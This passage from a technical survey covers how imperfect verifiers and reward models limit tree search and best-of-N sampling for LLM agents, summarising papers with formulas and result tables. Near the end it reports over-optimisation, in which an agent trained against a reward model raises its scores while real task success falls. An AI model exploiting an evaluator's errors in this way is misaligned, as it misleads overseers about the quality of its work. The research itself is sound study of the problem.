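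The fourth problem is that an evaluator can give competing branches the same score, which leaves the choice to chance. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model writes a string of 0s and 1s and gets a higher reward for each 1. The ideal sampler would write a 1 about 73% of the time. But the evaluator's scores lag one step behind, so both possible next digits always get the same score, and the model writes a 1 only half the time. The score does show whether a digit was a good choice once the model has written the next one, so a search that can backtrack can use that information. If later scores never distinguish the branches, backtracking only gives the search another random pick.

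### How errors add up over several levels

Suppose that exactly one branch at each level leads to a solution, that the search never returns to a branch it has dropped, and that the right branch survives pruning at each level with probability 0.9. The search then has a 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% chance of keeping the right branch through five levels and a 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% chance of keeping it through ten. To have a 90% chance over ten levels, it would need to keep the right branch at each level with a probability of about 99%.

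The calculation holds even if errors at different levels are dependent, as long as 0.9 is the chance that the right branch survives a level given that it survived all the earlier ones. But it assumes that this chance is the same on every task. If the right branch always survives on half the tasks and survives each level with probability 0.8 on the other half, the average survival rate is still 90% at the first level, but it is 55% over ten levels. The calculation also underestimates the chance of success on tasks that can be solved in several ways.

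If a search keeps only the top-scoring branch, we can use the evaluator's pairwise accuracy to estimate how often the right branch survives. Suppose the evaluator scores the right branch above any given wrong one 90% of the time, and there are four wrong siblings. If the four comparisons were independent, the right branch would come first 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time. But all four comparisons use the right branch's score, so when that score is low, the branch tends to lose several at once. This concentrates the losses in fewer cases and leaves more cases in which the right branch wins all four comparisons, so 66% is a lower bound.

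The bound assumes that the five scores are independent and never tie. If the scores of right and wrong branches also follow bell curves of equal width, the right branch comes first about 74% of the time. Without independence, it still comes first at least 60% of the time, because each of its four siblings beats it at most 10% of the time.

If a search has a 66% chance of choosing the right branch at each level, it has a 12% chance of still being on the right branch after five levels. At 74% per level, the chance is 22%. An evaluator with 90% pairwise accuracy is therefore far too weak for a search that always follows the top-scoring branch and never backtracks. Keeping several branches and being able to backtrack both help a great deal, which is one reason the discrimination errors in Chen and colleagues' text-to-SQL search did less damage than in this example.

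### Guided search can fall behind plain repetition

Yu, Li and Wang tested whether a guided search keeps its advantage as it gets bigger in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). They fine-tuned the open models Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B to solve problems from GSM8K and the harder MATH benchmark. Their beam search generated eight continuations of each of *b* partial solutions, then kept the best *b* continuations. They trained two evaluators for the search, a value function and a process reward model that predicts whether each step is correct.

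A beam search of width *b* ends with *b* complete solutions, so Yu and colleagues compared it with *b* independent attempts. They measured coverage, which is unaffected by errors in choosing among the finished solutions. The comparison favors the search, because the search generates about eight times as many steps for each finished solution.

With one solution each, the search was well ahead. On GSM8K, the process reward model gave it a lead of more than 20 points, but it was behind by 16 solutions and about 5 points behind at 32. On MATH, search with the value function lost its lead at just 4 solutions and was about 20 points behind at 32. The results for DeepSeekMath by difficulty level show where the losses were largest:

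| Lead over independent attempts, in points of coverage | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 4, left out of training | Level 5, left out of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value function, 1 solution | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 | +14.1 | +1.2 |
| Value function, 32 solutions | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 | −25.8 | −32.8 |
| Process reward model, 1 solution | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 | +8.1 | +5.0 |
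| Process reward model, 32 solutions | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 | −46.1 | −39.1 |

With the value function, the losses at 32 solutions grow with each level of difficulty, and grow further when the training data contains no problems of that level. The pattern is less regular for the process reward model, whose losses level off from Level 3. Yu and colleagues suspect that noisy training labels hurt that model.

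Wrong scores do more harm on hard problems because few of the candidates at each step can still lead to a right answer, so a few wrong scores are enough to remove them all. Yu and colleagues checked this by completing each partial solution several times and calling it valid if any completion was right. Among the problems that value-guided search failed to solve, 77% to 89% had a step where the model wrote at least one valid candidate but the search discarded all the valid ones. These failures were most common where valid candidates were rarest. The percentages may be somewhat too high, since one lucky completion out of 16 was enough for a MATH candidate to count as valid.

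The evaluator also ranks candidates less accurately on unfamiliar problems. Cinquin and colleagues found that their newer reward model's scores tracked correctness better on GSM8K and MATH, which it had been trained on, than on other benchmarks.

Independent attempts have another advantage at large sample sizes, because a wrong first step in one attempt doesn't affect the others, whereas a beam that drops every valid first step loses all 32 solutions. Coverage rewards that variety, but an agent without an oracle has to pick one solution. A beam with lower coverage but a larger share of correct solutions might still give it a better pick, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent would submit worse answers after a wider guided search.

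Yu and colleagues relied less on the scores by picking candidates at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen. The search then kept a valid candidate more often in every setting. The gain was at most 2 points on GSM8K but nearly 12 on Level 4 problems left out of training. They measured this gain only at the selection step, so how much it would add to final coverage is unknown.

### When looking further ahead makes decisions worse

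Researchers working on game-playing programs ran into a related problem decades ago. A chess program can rarely search to the end of the game, so it scores the positions some number of moves ahead and works backwards, assuming that each player will choose the move that looks best for them. In *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (1982), Nau described an infinite class of game trees in which searching deeper gives worse moves, an effect known as *lookahead pathology*. Nearly everyone had believed that searching deeper gave better moves.

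Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, later studied which features of a game bring it about. They identified three:

- **Many branches.** Each extra move is another chance for a bad position to get a score that is too high, and the search is drawn to the highest scores.
- **Low similarity between neighbouring states.** If nearby positions usually have the same true value, one wrong score matters less, because the program can find a good position next to the one it wanted. If they don't, a single error can turn a win into a loss.
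- **Coarse scores.** An evaluator with only a few possible values gives many positions the same score and can't separate the good from the slightly worse.

Researchers have found cases of the pathology in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the eight-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. The eight-puzzle is the closest of these to an agent's task because it has no opponent.

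*Heuristic Search as Evidential Reasoning* (Hansson and Mayer, 1989) explains how searching deeper can mislead a search. Most of the states that a deep search reaches are no closer to the goal than the starting point, contrary to the usual argument that later states are closer and so easier to score. A deeper search also reaches more states, which gives more chances for a wrong score to look best. Hansson and Mayer tested a program that searched the eight-puzzle to a fixed depth and moved towards the state with the shortest estimated distance to the goal. The program seemed to improve with depth until they changed the estimates at 17 of the puzzle's 181,440 states, so that it no longer had exact distances near the goal. Deeper search then soon stopped helping, and eventually the program chose little better than at random.

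One alternative treats each score as evidence with a known error rate and checks it against the scores of neighbouring states, whose true distances to the goal can differ by at most one move. It made good moves 70% of the time after examining about 175 states, while the original program needed about 6 million to do the same.

Findings conflict on other ways to prevent the pathology. *Thinking Too Much*, a study of pathfinding, describes earlier work in which consistent estimates that never exceed the true distance prevented it, and other work in which it was prevented by pessimistic estimates, which overstate the distance.

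*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) extended the finding to Monte Carlo tree search. It uses invented two-player games in which every position is a win or a loss. When a player can still win, one move always keeps the win, and each other move loses it with probability γ, the *critical rate*, so at γ = 1 only that one move keeps the win.

In games with γ = 1, a search of *N* positions provably becomes pathological if its exploration constant *c* is at least √(N³ / (2 ln N)), even when every position's score is perfect. A large *c* makes the search spread its visits evenly over the tree, so it judges each move by the average score of the positions below it. Deep in the tree, those averages become the same for good and bad moves. With two moves per position, for instance, the share of winning positions settles at two-thirds on even levels and one-third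 on odd levels, whichever move the player made first.

The bound on *c* is very large, about 330 for a search of only 100 positions. But in simulations with imperfect scores modelled on those of the chess program Stockfish, Nguyen and Ramanujan found the pathology at much lower values of *c*. It appeared in every setting they tried at γ = 1, mainly in those with many branches and a lot of exploration at γ = 0.9, and hardly at all at γ = 0.5. Their scores were finely graded, so the pathology does not require coarse scores.

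A web task can resemble these games. The agent has many possible clicks, one of them may lead to a dead end, and a judge may use only three grades. But a web agent has no opponent looking for its mistakes, and it can often undo a bad click.

### Backtracking at random

Rohatgi and colleagues have the strongest theoretical reply to the compounding of errors. Their algorithm, VGB, has a slightly different aim from the searches above. Instead of looking for the single best output, it tries to draw outputs *y* with probability proportional to

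π(y) · τ(y),

where π(y) is the language model's own probability of writing *y* and τ(y) is the final reward. If the reward is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, this means drawing only correct outputs, in the same proportions in which the model would write them.

The true value V\*(s) of a partial output *s* is the expected reward if the model continues from there by itself. With exact values, a sampler could choose each step with probability proportional to the model's probability times the value, and it would never need to go back. With approximate values V̂, small errors build up. In one of Rohatgi and colleagues' examples, the model writes a string of *a*'s, *b*'s and *c*'s, and any string without a *c* is correct. The evaluator overrates every string that ends in *a* by a factor of 1 + ε, so the sampler writes slightly too many *a*'s at each step. Over H steps, the distance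 between its output distribution and the target grows at least in proportion to ε√H, until it reaches a constant. With ε = 0.1 and 400 steps, the sampler writes about 210 *a*'s on average instead of 200, which is one standard deviation too many.

VGB adds the option of deleting the last step. From a partial output *s*, it stays where it is with probability 1/2, which the proof needs for technical reasons. Otherwise it chooses between these moves at random, in proportion to their weights:

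- add a step *a*, with weight π(a | s) · V̂(s + a)
- delete the last step, with weight V̂(s)

For example, suppose *s* has a score of 0.2 and the model is equally likely to continue in two ways. If the continuations score 0.6 and 0.2, their weights are 0.3 and 0.1, and VGB goes back one time in three. If both score 0.1, their weights are 0.05 each, and it goes back two times in three. VGB goes back more often when the next steps score worse than the current score predicted, which lets it use later information to correct an earlier choice.

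When all the values are exact, the weights of the continuations add up to V\*(s), so the walk goes back as often as forward. This makes VGB slow, because such a walk needs on the order of H² moves to cover a distance of H.

The main theorem assumes that the final reward is exact and that every other score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value, in either direction. VGB then needs about H²(1 + ε)⁴ · log(1/δ) moves, leaving out smaller factors, for its finished outputs to follow the target distribution to within δ, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The walk may stop on an unfinished output and have to be rerun, which brings the total to about H³, though a known refinement reduces this to H². Errors in the scores therefore slow the search but don't change the distribution it converges to. If scores can be off by a factor of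 two, the bound on the number of moves is 16 times larger than with exact scores, regardless of the output's length.

A second theorem drops the assumption that the final reward is exact and requires only that the errors be small on average over good outputs. It gives a weaker guarantee that, for most good outputs, VGB's chance of producing each one is not too far below the target probability.

Both theorems assume that the judge avoids errors that real judges make. If a judge gives 0 to a page from which the task can still succeed, the score is wrong by an infinite factor. Rohatgi and colleagues show that keeping scores within a fixed amount of the truth is not enough either. Early in a hard task, the true chance of success may be 0.001, and an error of 0.01 would be ten times the true chance.

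The experiments were small and involved no web or software agents. On a synthetic task designed to delay the evaluator's feedback, VGB found a correct output faster than the sampler without backtracking, and its advantage grew as outputs got longer. When both methods wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB's correct outputs had a more accurate spread of lengths, but the methods were about equal on the other two measures. On a live website, backtracking would also be slow and sometimes impossible.

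*Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the VGB paper, obtains a stronger guarantee without backtracking. It analyses *particle filtering*, which extends many partial outputs and, after each step, copies those whose scores have risen and drops those whose scores have fallen. The partial outputs can be extended in parallel, so the method takes time proportional to H rather than H². With 32 partial outputs, it beat picking the best of 32 complete solutions on most problems in a MATH test set.

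Golowich and colleagues found that, on maths problems, more accurate evaluator values were not associated with greater success, and the search often did better where the values were further from the truth. This result does not fit easily with the view that better scores make better searches, and they leave it unexplained. Their theory predicts how closely the search matches a target distribution, and did so well in simpler tests, but the number of right answers evidently depends on something else too.

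*Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) applies the idea behind VGB to models that generate continuous data by removing noise in stages. There too, worse intermediate scores slowed the method but did not change the target, as long as the final reward was exact.

### Scoring promise and progress

The other reply is to train an evaluator whose step scores are better suited to search. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, argue that an agent's action is seldom simply correct or incorrect. An agent that wants to post a comment may first have to leave the page and log in, which looks like a step away from the goal. They therefore train a process reward model on two quantities. *Promise* is the chance that the task will succeed after the action, written Q(s_t, a_t). *Progress* is the change in that chance since the previous action:

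A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) − Q(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}).

The training loss is the squared error in promise plus the squared error in progress. During search the model still returns a single score for each action, so progress affects the search only through training. Training on progress makes sense because sibling actions share the same previous state, so a model that correctly predicts each sibling's change from that state will also rank the siblings correctly.

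Xi and colleagues compute the training targets from each trajectory's final result and the model's current predictions for its steps, which avoids running many extra rollouts from every step. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, this method needed about half as many sampled tokens as labelling by rollouts and gave better search results.

The experiment compared AgentPRM with an outcome reward model and with a value model trained on promise alone. The agent, Qwen2.5-3B, plays TextCraft, a text game about crafting items from recipes. In the beam search results below, "4×4" means the search keeps four partial trajectories and tries four actions from each.

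| Success rate | WebShop 2×2 | 4×4 | 8×8 | TextCraft 2×2 | 4×4 | 8×8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome reward model | 51.0% | 59.0% | 57.0% | 38.1% | 41.2% | 43.3% |
| Value model (promise only) | 50.5% | 59.0% | 54.5% | 39.1% | 40.2% | 44.3% |
| AgentPRM | 61.0% | 72.5% | 76.0% | 47.4% | 51.5% | 56.7% |

On WebShop, the outcome reward model and the value model both did slightly worse with the widest beam than with the middle one, while AgentPRM kept improving. The harm from a weak evaluator was clearer with a smaller agent, Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose success rate with the outcome reward model fell from 19.5% to 8.0% as the beam widened. But with the value model, its success rate rose from 30.0% to 57.5%, compared with 62.5% for AgentPRM. When Xi and colleagues chose among complete attempts instead, AgentPRM again improved more steadily than the other evaluators as the number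 of attempts grew.

Xi and colleagues used only about 100 tasks per environment and report no significance tests. AgentPRM's 19-point lead on WebShop at the widest setting is too large to be chance, but chance might explain its 12-point lead on TextCraft. In BabyAI, a grid world where the agent follows written instructions, AgentPRM barely beat the value model with the widest beam (89.8 against 89.1). Removing the progress term from training lowered the results with both kinds of search, so the term accounts for at least part of the gain. On GSM8K maths problems, where the same method treats each line of reasoning as an action, AgentPRM's lead over the outcome reward model at the widest setting was also small (73.4% against 72.9%).

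## Why false positives grow with the number of candidates

A wider search makes it more likely that the agent writes a correct answer, but also that the evaluator accepts a wrong one. For example, one HumanEval task is to write a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. The original tests use only lists of integers, so a program can pass them even if it turns 2.7 into 2. Stroebl and colleagues found this bug in a program written by CodeGen-6B, an early coding model. The more wrong programs an agent writes, the more likely one of them has a bug the tests miss.

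### On one task, success levels off at the evaluator's precision

Iyengar derives the exact chance of success when the evaluator accepts or rejects each attempt separately and the agent submits one of the accepted attempts at random. If the evaluator accepts none, the agent submits nothing and fails. Iyengar assumes that attempts at the same task are independent.

Let p be the chance that one attempt is correct, τ the evaluator's true positive rate and f its false positive rate. An attempt is both correct and accepted with probability

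a = τp.

The evaluator accepts an attempt, rightly or wrongly, with probability

s = a + f(1 − p).

It rejects all N attempts with probability (1 − s)^N, so it accepts at least one with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. Each accepted attempt is correct with probability a/s, which is the evaluator's precision on this task, and a random pick from the accepted attempts has the same probability of being correct. Selected success is therefore

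S_N = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N).

As N grows, the second factor goes to 1 and selected success levels off at a/s. Coverage, 1 − (1 − p)^N, goes to 1 if the agent can solve the task at all.

With p = 0.1, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.05, a is 0.09, s is 0.135 and the ceiling is two-thirds:

| Attempts | Coverage | Submits a correct answer | Submits a wrong answer | Submits nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
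| 1 | 10.0% | 9.0% | 4.5% | 86.5% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 51.0% | 25.5% | 23.5% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 66.7% | 33.3% | nearly 0% |

This evaluator rejects 95% of wrong attempts, yet after 100 attempts the agent submits a wrong answer one time in three. In every row, a third of the submitted answers are wrong. Wrong submissions become more common with more attempts only because the agent submits an answer more often.

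The ceiling follows from the odds rule described earlier. The odds that an attempt is correct start at 1:9, and acceptance multiplies them by τ/f = 18 to give 2:1. With many attempts, τ and f matter only through their ratio, so reducing f usually helps more than raising τ. Raising τ from 0.9 to 1 increases the ceiling from 67% to 69%, while halving f increases it to 80%.

A stricter evaluator with τ = 0.5 and f = 0.01 has a ceiling of 85%. It rejects half of the correct attempts, so selected success after ten attempts is 39%, compared with 51% for the more lenient evaluator. After 100 attempts, the stricter evaluator reaches 85% and the lenient one 67%. The best acceptance threshold therefore depends on how many attempts the agent can make.

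Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, reach the same ceiling by a different route. For an agent that resamples until the evaluator accepts something, they write the shortfall from perfect success as

(1 − p) · (1 − (p/s) · J), with J = τ − f.

J is *Youden's index*, a common measure of how well a test separates two groups. For the lenient evaluator, the formula gives 0.9 × (1 − 0.741 × 0.85) = 0.33, as in the table. But J alone is a poor guide to the ceiling, because s also depends on τ and f. The strict evaluator has a higher ceiling than the lenient one, even though its J is 0.49 and the lenient evaluator's is 0.85.

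False positives matter much less when the agent makes few attempts. Iyengar compares an evaluator with one that has the same true positive rate but never accepts a wrong candidate, and proves that the success rates of their selected candidates differ by at most N·f, where N is the number of attempts and f is the false positive rate. If f is 0.1%, false positives lower the success rate by at most one percentage point over ten attempts.

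The formula also implies that an agent may as well stop at the first accepted attempt, because further attempts will not make its answer more likely to be correct. In Iyengar's simulations on CodeContests, stopping there gave about the same success as a fixed number of attempts and used 5% to 25% less of the budget.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) shows the effect of evaluator errors on real samples by flipping a share of a perfect evaluator's verdicts on a small model's answers to 512 GSM8K questions, with 32 answers per question. The "predicted" column gives the formula's result if the model had the same solve rate, about 21%, on every question.

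| Verdicts flipped | Selected success, best of 32 | Predicted with equal solve rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 77.2% | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 53.1% | 71% |
| 30% | 28.7% | 38% |
| 50% | 21.1% | 21% |

At 50% the verdicts carry no information, and selection does no better than a random pick. An evaluator that checked only the answer's format did no better either, at 21.3%. The results in the first three rows are lower than predicted because the questions are not equally hard. The model never solved 23% of them in 32 attempts, and on questions it rarely solves, even a 10% false positive rate lets through more wrong answers than right ones.

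### Across tasks, late acceptances are more often wrong

On a single task, the evaluator's precision does not change with the number of candidates, N. Across a set of tasks, precision falls as N grows. The agent gets an accepted answer on most easy tasks within a few attempts, so further attempts mainly add accepted answers on hard tasks, where a larger share of them are wrong.

Suppose the agent solves half of its tasks with probability 0.5 per attempt and the other half with probability 0.01. The evaluator again has τ = 0.9 and f = 0.05. Its precision is 95% on the easy tasks and 15% on the hard ones.

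| Attempts per task | Correct answer | Wrong answer | No answer | Precision over all tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 23% | 4% | 73% | 86% |
| 10 | 51% | 22% | 27% | 70% |
| 50 | 55% | 43% | 2% | 56% |

Going from 10 attempts to 50 adds 4 points of correct answers and 21 points of wrong ones. A benchmark that reports only the success rate would show this as a small improvement.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Mining or Synthesis?* that the more attempts an agent makes before the evaluator first accepts an answer, the more likely that answer is to be wrong. They assume that the evaluator accepts every correct answer, has the same false positive rate on every task, and starts with no information about the agent's solve rate.

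Their simpler estimate shows the size of the effect. If the first acceptance comes at attempt N, the evaluator accepts roughly one attempt in N. With a false-positive rate of f = 5%, an answer accepted at the second attempt has about a 5% chance of being wrong, and one accepted at the tenth has a 47% chance. At the twentieth attempt, the estimate reaches 100%, because false positives alone would account for the acceptance. This overstates the risk, since an agent with a low solve rate does sometimes succeed, but the proof shows without this estimate that later acceptances are more likely to be wrong.

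Rao and colleagues also had human experts check accepted solutions to maths problems, grouped by how many attempts it took to get a mix of accepted and rejected solutions:

| Share of accepted solutions judged wrong | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human experts | 28.0% | 35.0% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

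The values in all three rows rise, but the language models found at most about half as many errors as the experts. Rao and colleagues focus on selecting training data, where one worry is a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. The same solution would count as a success on a benchmark that checks only the final answer.

The false positive rate can also vary between tasks. Iyengar used the public example tests in CodeContests as the evaluator, and the tests accepted no wrong programs on most tasks but many on a few. In that case, success levels off slowly because extra attempts still help on the tasks with good tests.

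### Can a weak model catch up by trying more often?

Stroebl and colleagues measured the ceiling for many models on HumanEval and on MBPP, another set of short Python tasks. They again used each benchmark's original tests as the evaluator and a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct. They used at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. For Command Light, a weak model that often failed to produce any passing program, they generated 1,000 per HumanEval task.

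With unlimited attempts, a model's success rate would approach the share of its passing programs that are correct, averaged over tasks. This limit rose almost linearly with the model's accuracy on a single attempt. For several models, the limit was below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so no amount of resampling would let them match it.

The original tests were worse on some tasks than on others. Fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct on 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, and these tasks account for much of the difference between models. Better tests for them would raise the ceiling most for weak models. Human programmers wrote the tests in this experiment, but an agent in use would often have to write its own, and those tests might also reject correct programs.

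### The best number of attempts when a wrong answer has a cost

If a wrong answer is no worse than no answer, extra attempts never reduce the expected benefit under this selection rule. Stroebl and colleagues instead gave a correct program a value of 1 and a wrong but accepted program a penalty between 0 and 8. They shuffled the order of each model's 200 programs 1,000 times and calculated the average reward for each limit on the number of attempts.

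When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. This calculation included no penalty for computation, so the limit comes entirely from false positives.

A simple model by Stroebl and colleagues explains why the best number is so low. For Llama 3.1 8B, it treats 58% of HumanEval tasks as easy, with a solve rate of 0.87, and 42% as hard, with a solve rate of 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These figures give the following chances for each attempt, if the tests have rejected all the earlier ones:

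| Attempt | Chance that the task is hard | Correct program, accepted | Wrong program, accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 42% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 83% | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 97% | 15% | 21% |

A single rejection is strong evidence that the task is hard, since the tests reject only one attempt in ten on easy tasks. By the third attempt, the agent is more likely to submit a wrong program than a correct one. That attempt is worth making only if the harm from a wrong program is less than about 0.7 times the benefit of a correct one. The limit is about 1.4 times the benefit for the second attempt and about 5 times for the first. If the harm is greater than that, the agent shouldn't attempt the task at all.

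The real data don't fit this model neatly. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B, but much more slowly for the Code Llama and Command models. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference, so a limit on attempts that suits one agent may not suit another.

### Strong models make mistakes that are harder to catch

Weak models have lower ceilings even though, as described earlier, the HumanEval tests catch a larger share of their wrong programs. Suppose a weak model solves 10% of its tasks and a strong one 90%, and the tests accept every correct program. Suppose the tests also accept 1.5% of the weak model's wrong programs and 31% of the strong model's, the lowest and highest false positive rates that Iyengar measured. By the formula, 88% of the weak model's accepted programs are then correct, compared with 97% of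 the strong model's.

This advantage comes from solving more tasks, so it may not hold on tasks the strong model finds hard. If both models solve a task 10% of the time and each keeps its own false positive rate, 88% of the weak model's accepted programs are correct, compared with 26% of the strong model's. Nobody has measured this directly, and the false positive rates may well differ on such tasks. Still, an evaluator tested on a weak agent may not be good enough for a stronger one.

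Iyengar reports that f rises very regularly with single-attempt accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.97 across 17 models on HumanEval and 0.95 across ten on MBPP. A likely explanation is that a strong model's failures tend to be near misses, such as a program that handles every case except an empty list, and tests that cover few cases don't catch them.

Reward models show a similar pattern, but adjusting the threshold for each generating model removes it. Iyengar compared wrong answers from the 70B and 8B versions of Llama 3.1 to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition maths problems. The larger model's wrong answers passed a fixed threshold more often with 16 of 19 reward models. That number fell to nine when he set the threshold separately for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. The reward models had generally given the larger model's answers higher scores, whether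 right or wrong. A pass-or-fail test suite has no threshold to adjust, so the only remedy there is to write better tests.

### Picking the highest score

Many agents submit the highest-scoring attempt instead of a random accepted one. As the number of attempts grows, the probability that the submitted attempt is correct approaches the precision at the top of the score range, which can be higher or lower than a/s.

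Suppose two evaluators, A and B, give each attempt one of three scores: low, high or top. They score 1,000 attempts at a task with a solve rate of 10%:

| | Evaluator A: correct | A: wrong | Evaluator B: correct | B: wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 30 | 3 | 10 | 15 |
| High | 60 | 42 | 80 | 30 |
| Low | 10 | 855 | 10 | 855 |

If "high" or "top" counts as acceptance, both evaluators accept 90 correct attempts and 45 wrong ones, exactly like the lenient evaluator above. But the top score is right 91% of the time with A and 40% with B, and this eventually decides the result:

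| Selected success | 1 attempt | 10 | 20 | 100 | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random accepted attempt | 9% | 51% | 63% | 67% | 67% |
| Highest score, evaluator A | 10% | 54% | 71% | 90% | 91% |
| Highest score, evaluator B | 10% | 49% | 56% | 43% | 40% |

With B, success rises to 56% and then falls, although coverage keeps rising. Choosing at random among accepted attempts can't cause this decline on a single task. Success falls this way only if the highest scores are less reliable than somewhat lower ones, as they are with B, where attempts rated "high" are right 73% of the time.

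*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the limit with an *ROC curve*, which plots an evaluator's true positive rate against its false positive rate as the acceptance threshold moves from strict to lenient. The slope at the strict end corresponds to τ/f above. Evaluator A gives the top score to 30% of correct attempts and 0.33% of wrong ones, so its slope is 90 and the odds that the selected attempt is correct rise from 1:9 to 10:1. Evaluator B's slope is 6, which raises the odds only to 2:3. Resampling with an ever stricter threshold leads to the same limit as picking the best of ever more attempts.

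Dorner and colleagues also prove that results with few attempts generally can't predict results with many. The outcome of a small search depends on how the evaluator scores ordinary candidates, while the outcome of a very large one depends only on the few candidates with extreme scores. Evaluators A and B are 5 points apart at ten attempts and 47 points apart at 100. For resampling with a threshold, Dorner and colleagues show that any results seen so far are consistent with some evaluators for which success ends at 0% and others for which it ends at 100%. If higher scores are always at least as reliable as lower ones, success can't decline, but it may stop improving at once or keep rising to 100%. On some GSM8K questions, real evaluators that performed equally well with few attempts diverged with more.

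The same scoring method can do well on one benchmark and badly on another. Iyengar tested scores from Weaver, a system that combines many weak evaluators, on answers by Llama 3.1 70B. On MATH-500, the answer with the highest Weaver score among 4 to 64 candidates was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for answers selected by language-model judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the answer with the highest Weaver score was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for answers accepted by a single judge call. More judges don't always help, since a third of the wrong MATH-500 answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Evaluators of software patches also differ. In *SWE-World* (2026), results from one learned verifier stopped improving at about five candidates, while results from another were still improving at eight.

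Majority voting is top-score selection where an answer's score is the number of attempts that reached it. With enough attempts, the vote always picks the model's most common answer, so its accuracy approaches the share of problems on which that answer is correct. For Llama 3 8B on 128 MATH problems, Iyengar found that the vote stayed near 43% accuracy while coverage rose to 98%. The model could produce a correct answer to nearly every problem, but on more than half of the problems it produced one particular wrong answer more often than the correct one.

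### Selecting for overestimated scores

A candidate's score reflects both its quality and the evaluator's error. Picking the highest score favors both good candidates and those the evaluator happens to overrate, so the winner's score tends to be too high. This overestimate grows with the number of candidates because the largest error tends to grow too. If the evaluator's errors are normally distributed, the largest is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean among 10 candidates and about 3.2 among 1,000.

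An inflated score isn't a problem if correct candidates still score highest. When the scores of correct and wrong candidates follow bell curves of equal width, and correct ones score higher on average, the share of candidates that are correct approaches 100% as the score rises. But this share can fall at high scores if wrong candidates' scores vary more. Suppose one candidate in ten is correct, correct candidates average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong ones average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. A candidate with a score of 3 is correct 29% of the time, but one with a score of 5 is correct only 5% of the time. A search wide enough to find many candidates with scores of 5 would nearly always submit a wrong answer, even though correct candidates score higher on average.

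*Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) reports that reward models scoring Python programs tended to overrate those that looked right but had a basic fault, such as using the wrong division operator or changing a list while looping over it. These programs ranked about 31 places too high on average. A filter that uses little compute can remove many of them before the reward model scores them.

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, looked for this effect in an agent. The study's method is called AgentPRM, like the one by Xi and colleagues, but it is a different system. A small model, Llama 3.2 3B, plays ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. At each turn, the agent writes N candidate actions and takes the one that a process reward model scores highest. Choudhury trained the reward model and the agent in alternation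 over three rounds, then tested them on 134 unfamiliar games:

| Agent | Success without selection | Best of 16 at each turn | Extra games won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the first round | 64.9% | 67.9% | 4 |
| After one round | 73.9% | 84.3% | 14 |
| After two rounds | 85.8% | 88.8% | 4 |
| After three rounds | 88.1% | 91.0% | 4 |

Raising N from 1 to 32 helped the two earlier agents considerably but added little for the two later ones. Choudhury attributes this plateau both to limited room for improvement and to *over-optimisation*, in which selection raises the score without raising real success. Limited room can't explain the whole table, because best of 16 recovered only four of the 47 games that the first agent lost without selection. The first two rows use the same reward model, so they evidently differ because training made the agent's candidates better suited to selection.

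Over-optimisation is harder to establish from these results. Choudhury did not test selection with an oracle, so there is no way to tell how often the reward model failed to select a good action and how often none of the 16 actions was good. The difference of four games could also be due to chance.

The evidence from training is clearer. Training an agent against a reward model also favors actions the model overrates, and more strongly than picking from 16 candidates does, because the agent learns to produce those actions more often. With a reward model trained on 10,000 rollouts, the agent's success rate peaked at 82% after 400 training steps and then fell to 70%, while the reward model's scores kept rising. Choudhury tried to detect the problem by training several reward models on different parts of the data, but all of their scores rose too.

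## Unit tests, learned verifiers and hidden tests on software tasks

An agent that repairs software ends each attempt with a *patch*, a set of edits to the code. Several evaluators can rank the same pool of patches, which allows a cleaner comparison of the evaluators than a tree search does.

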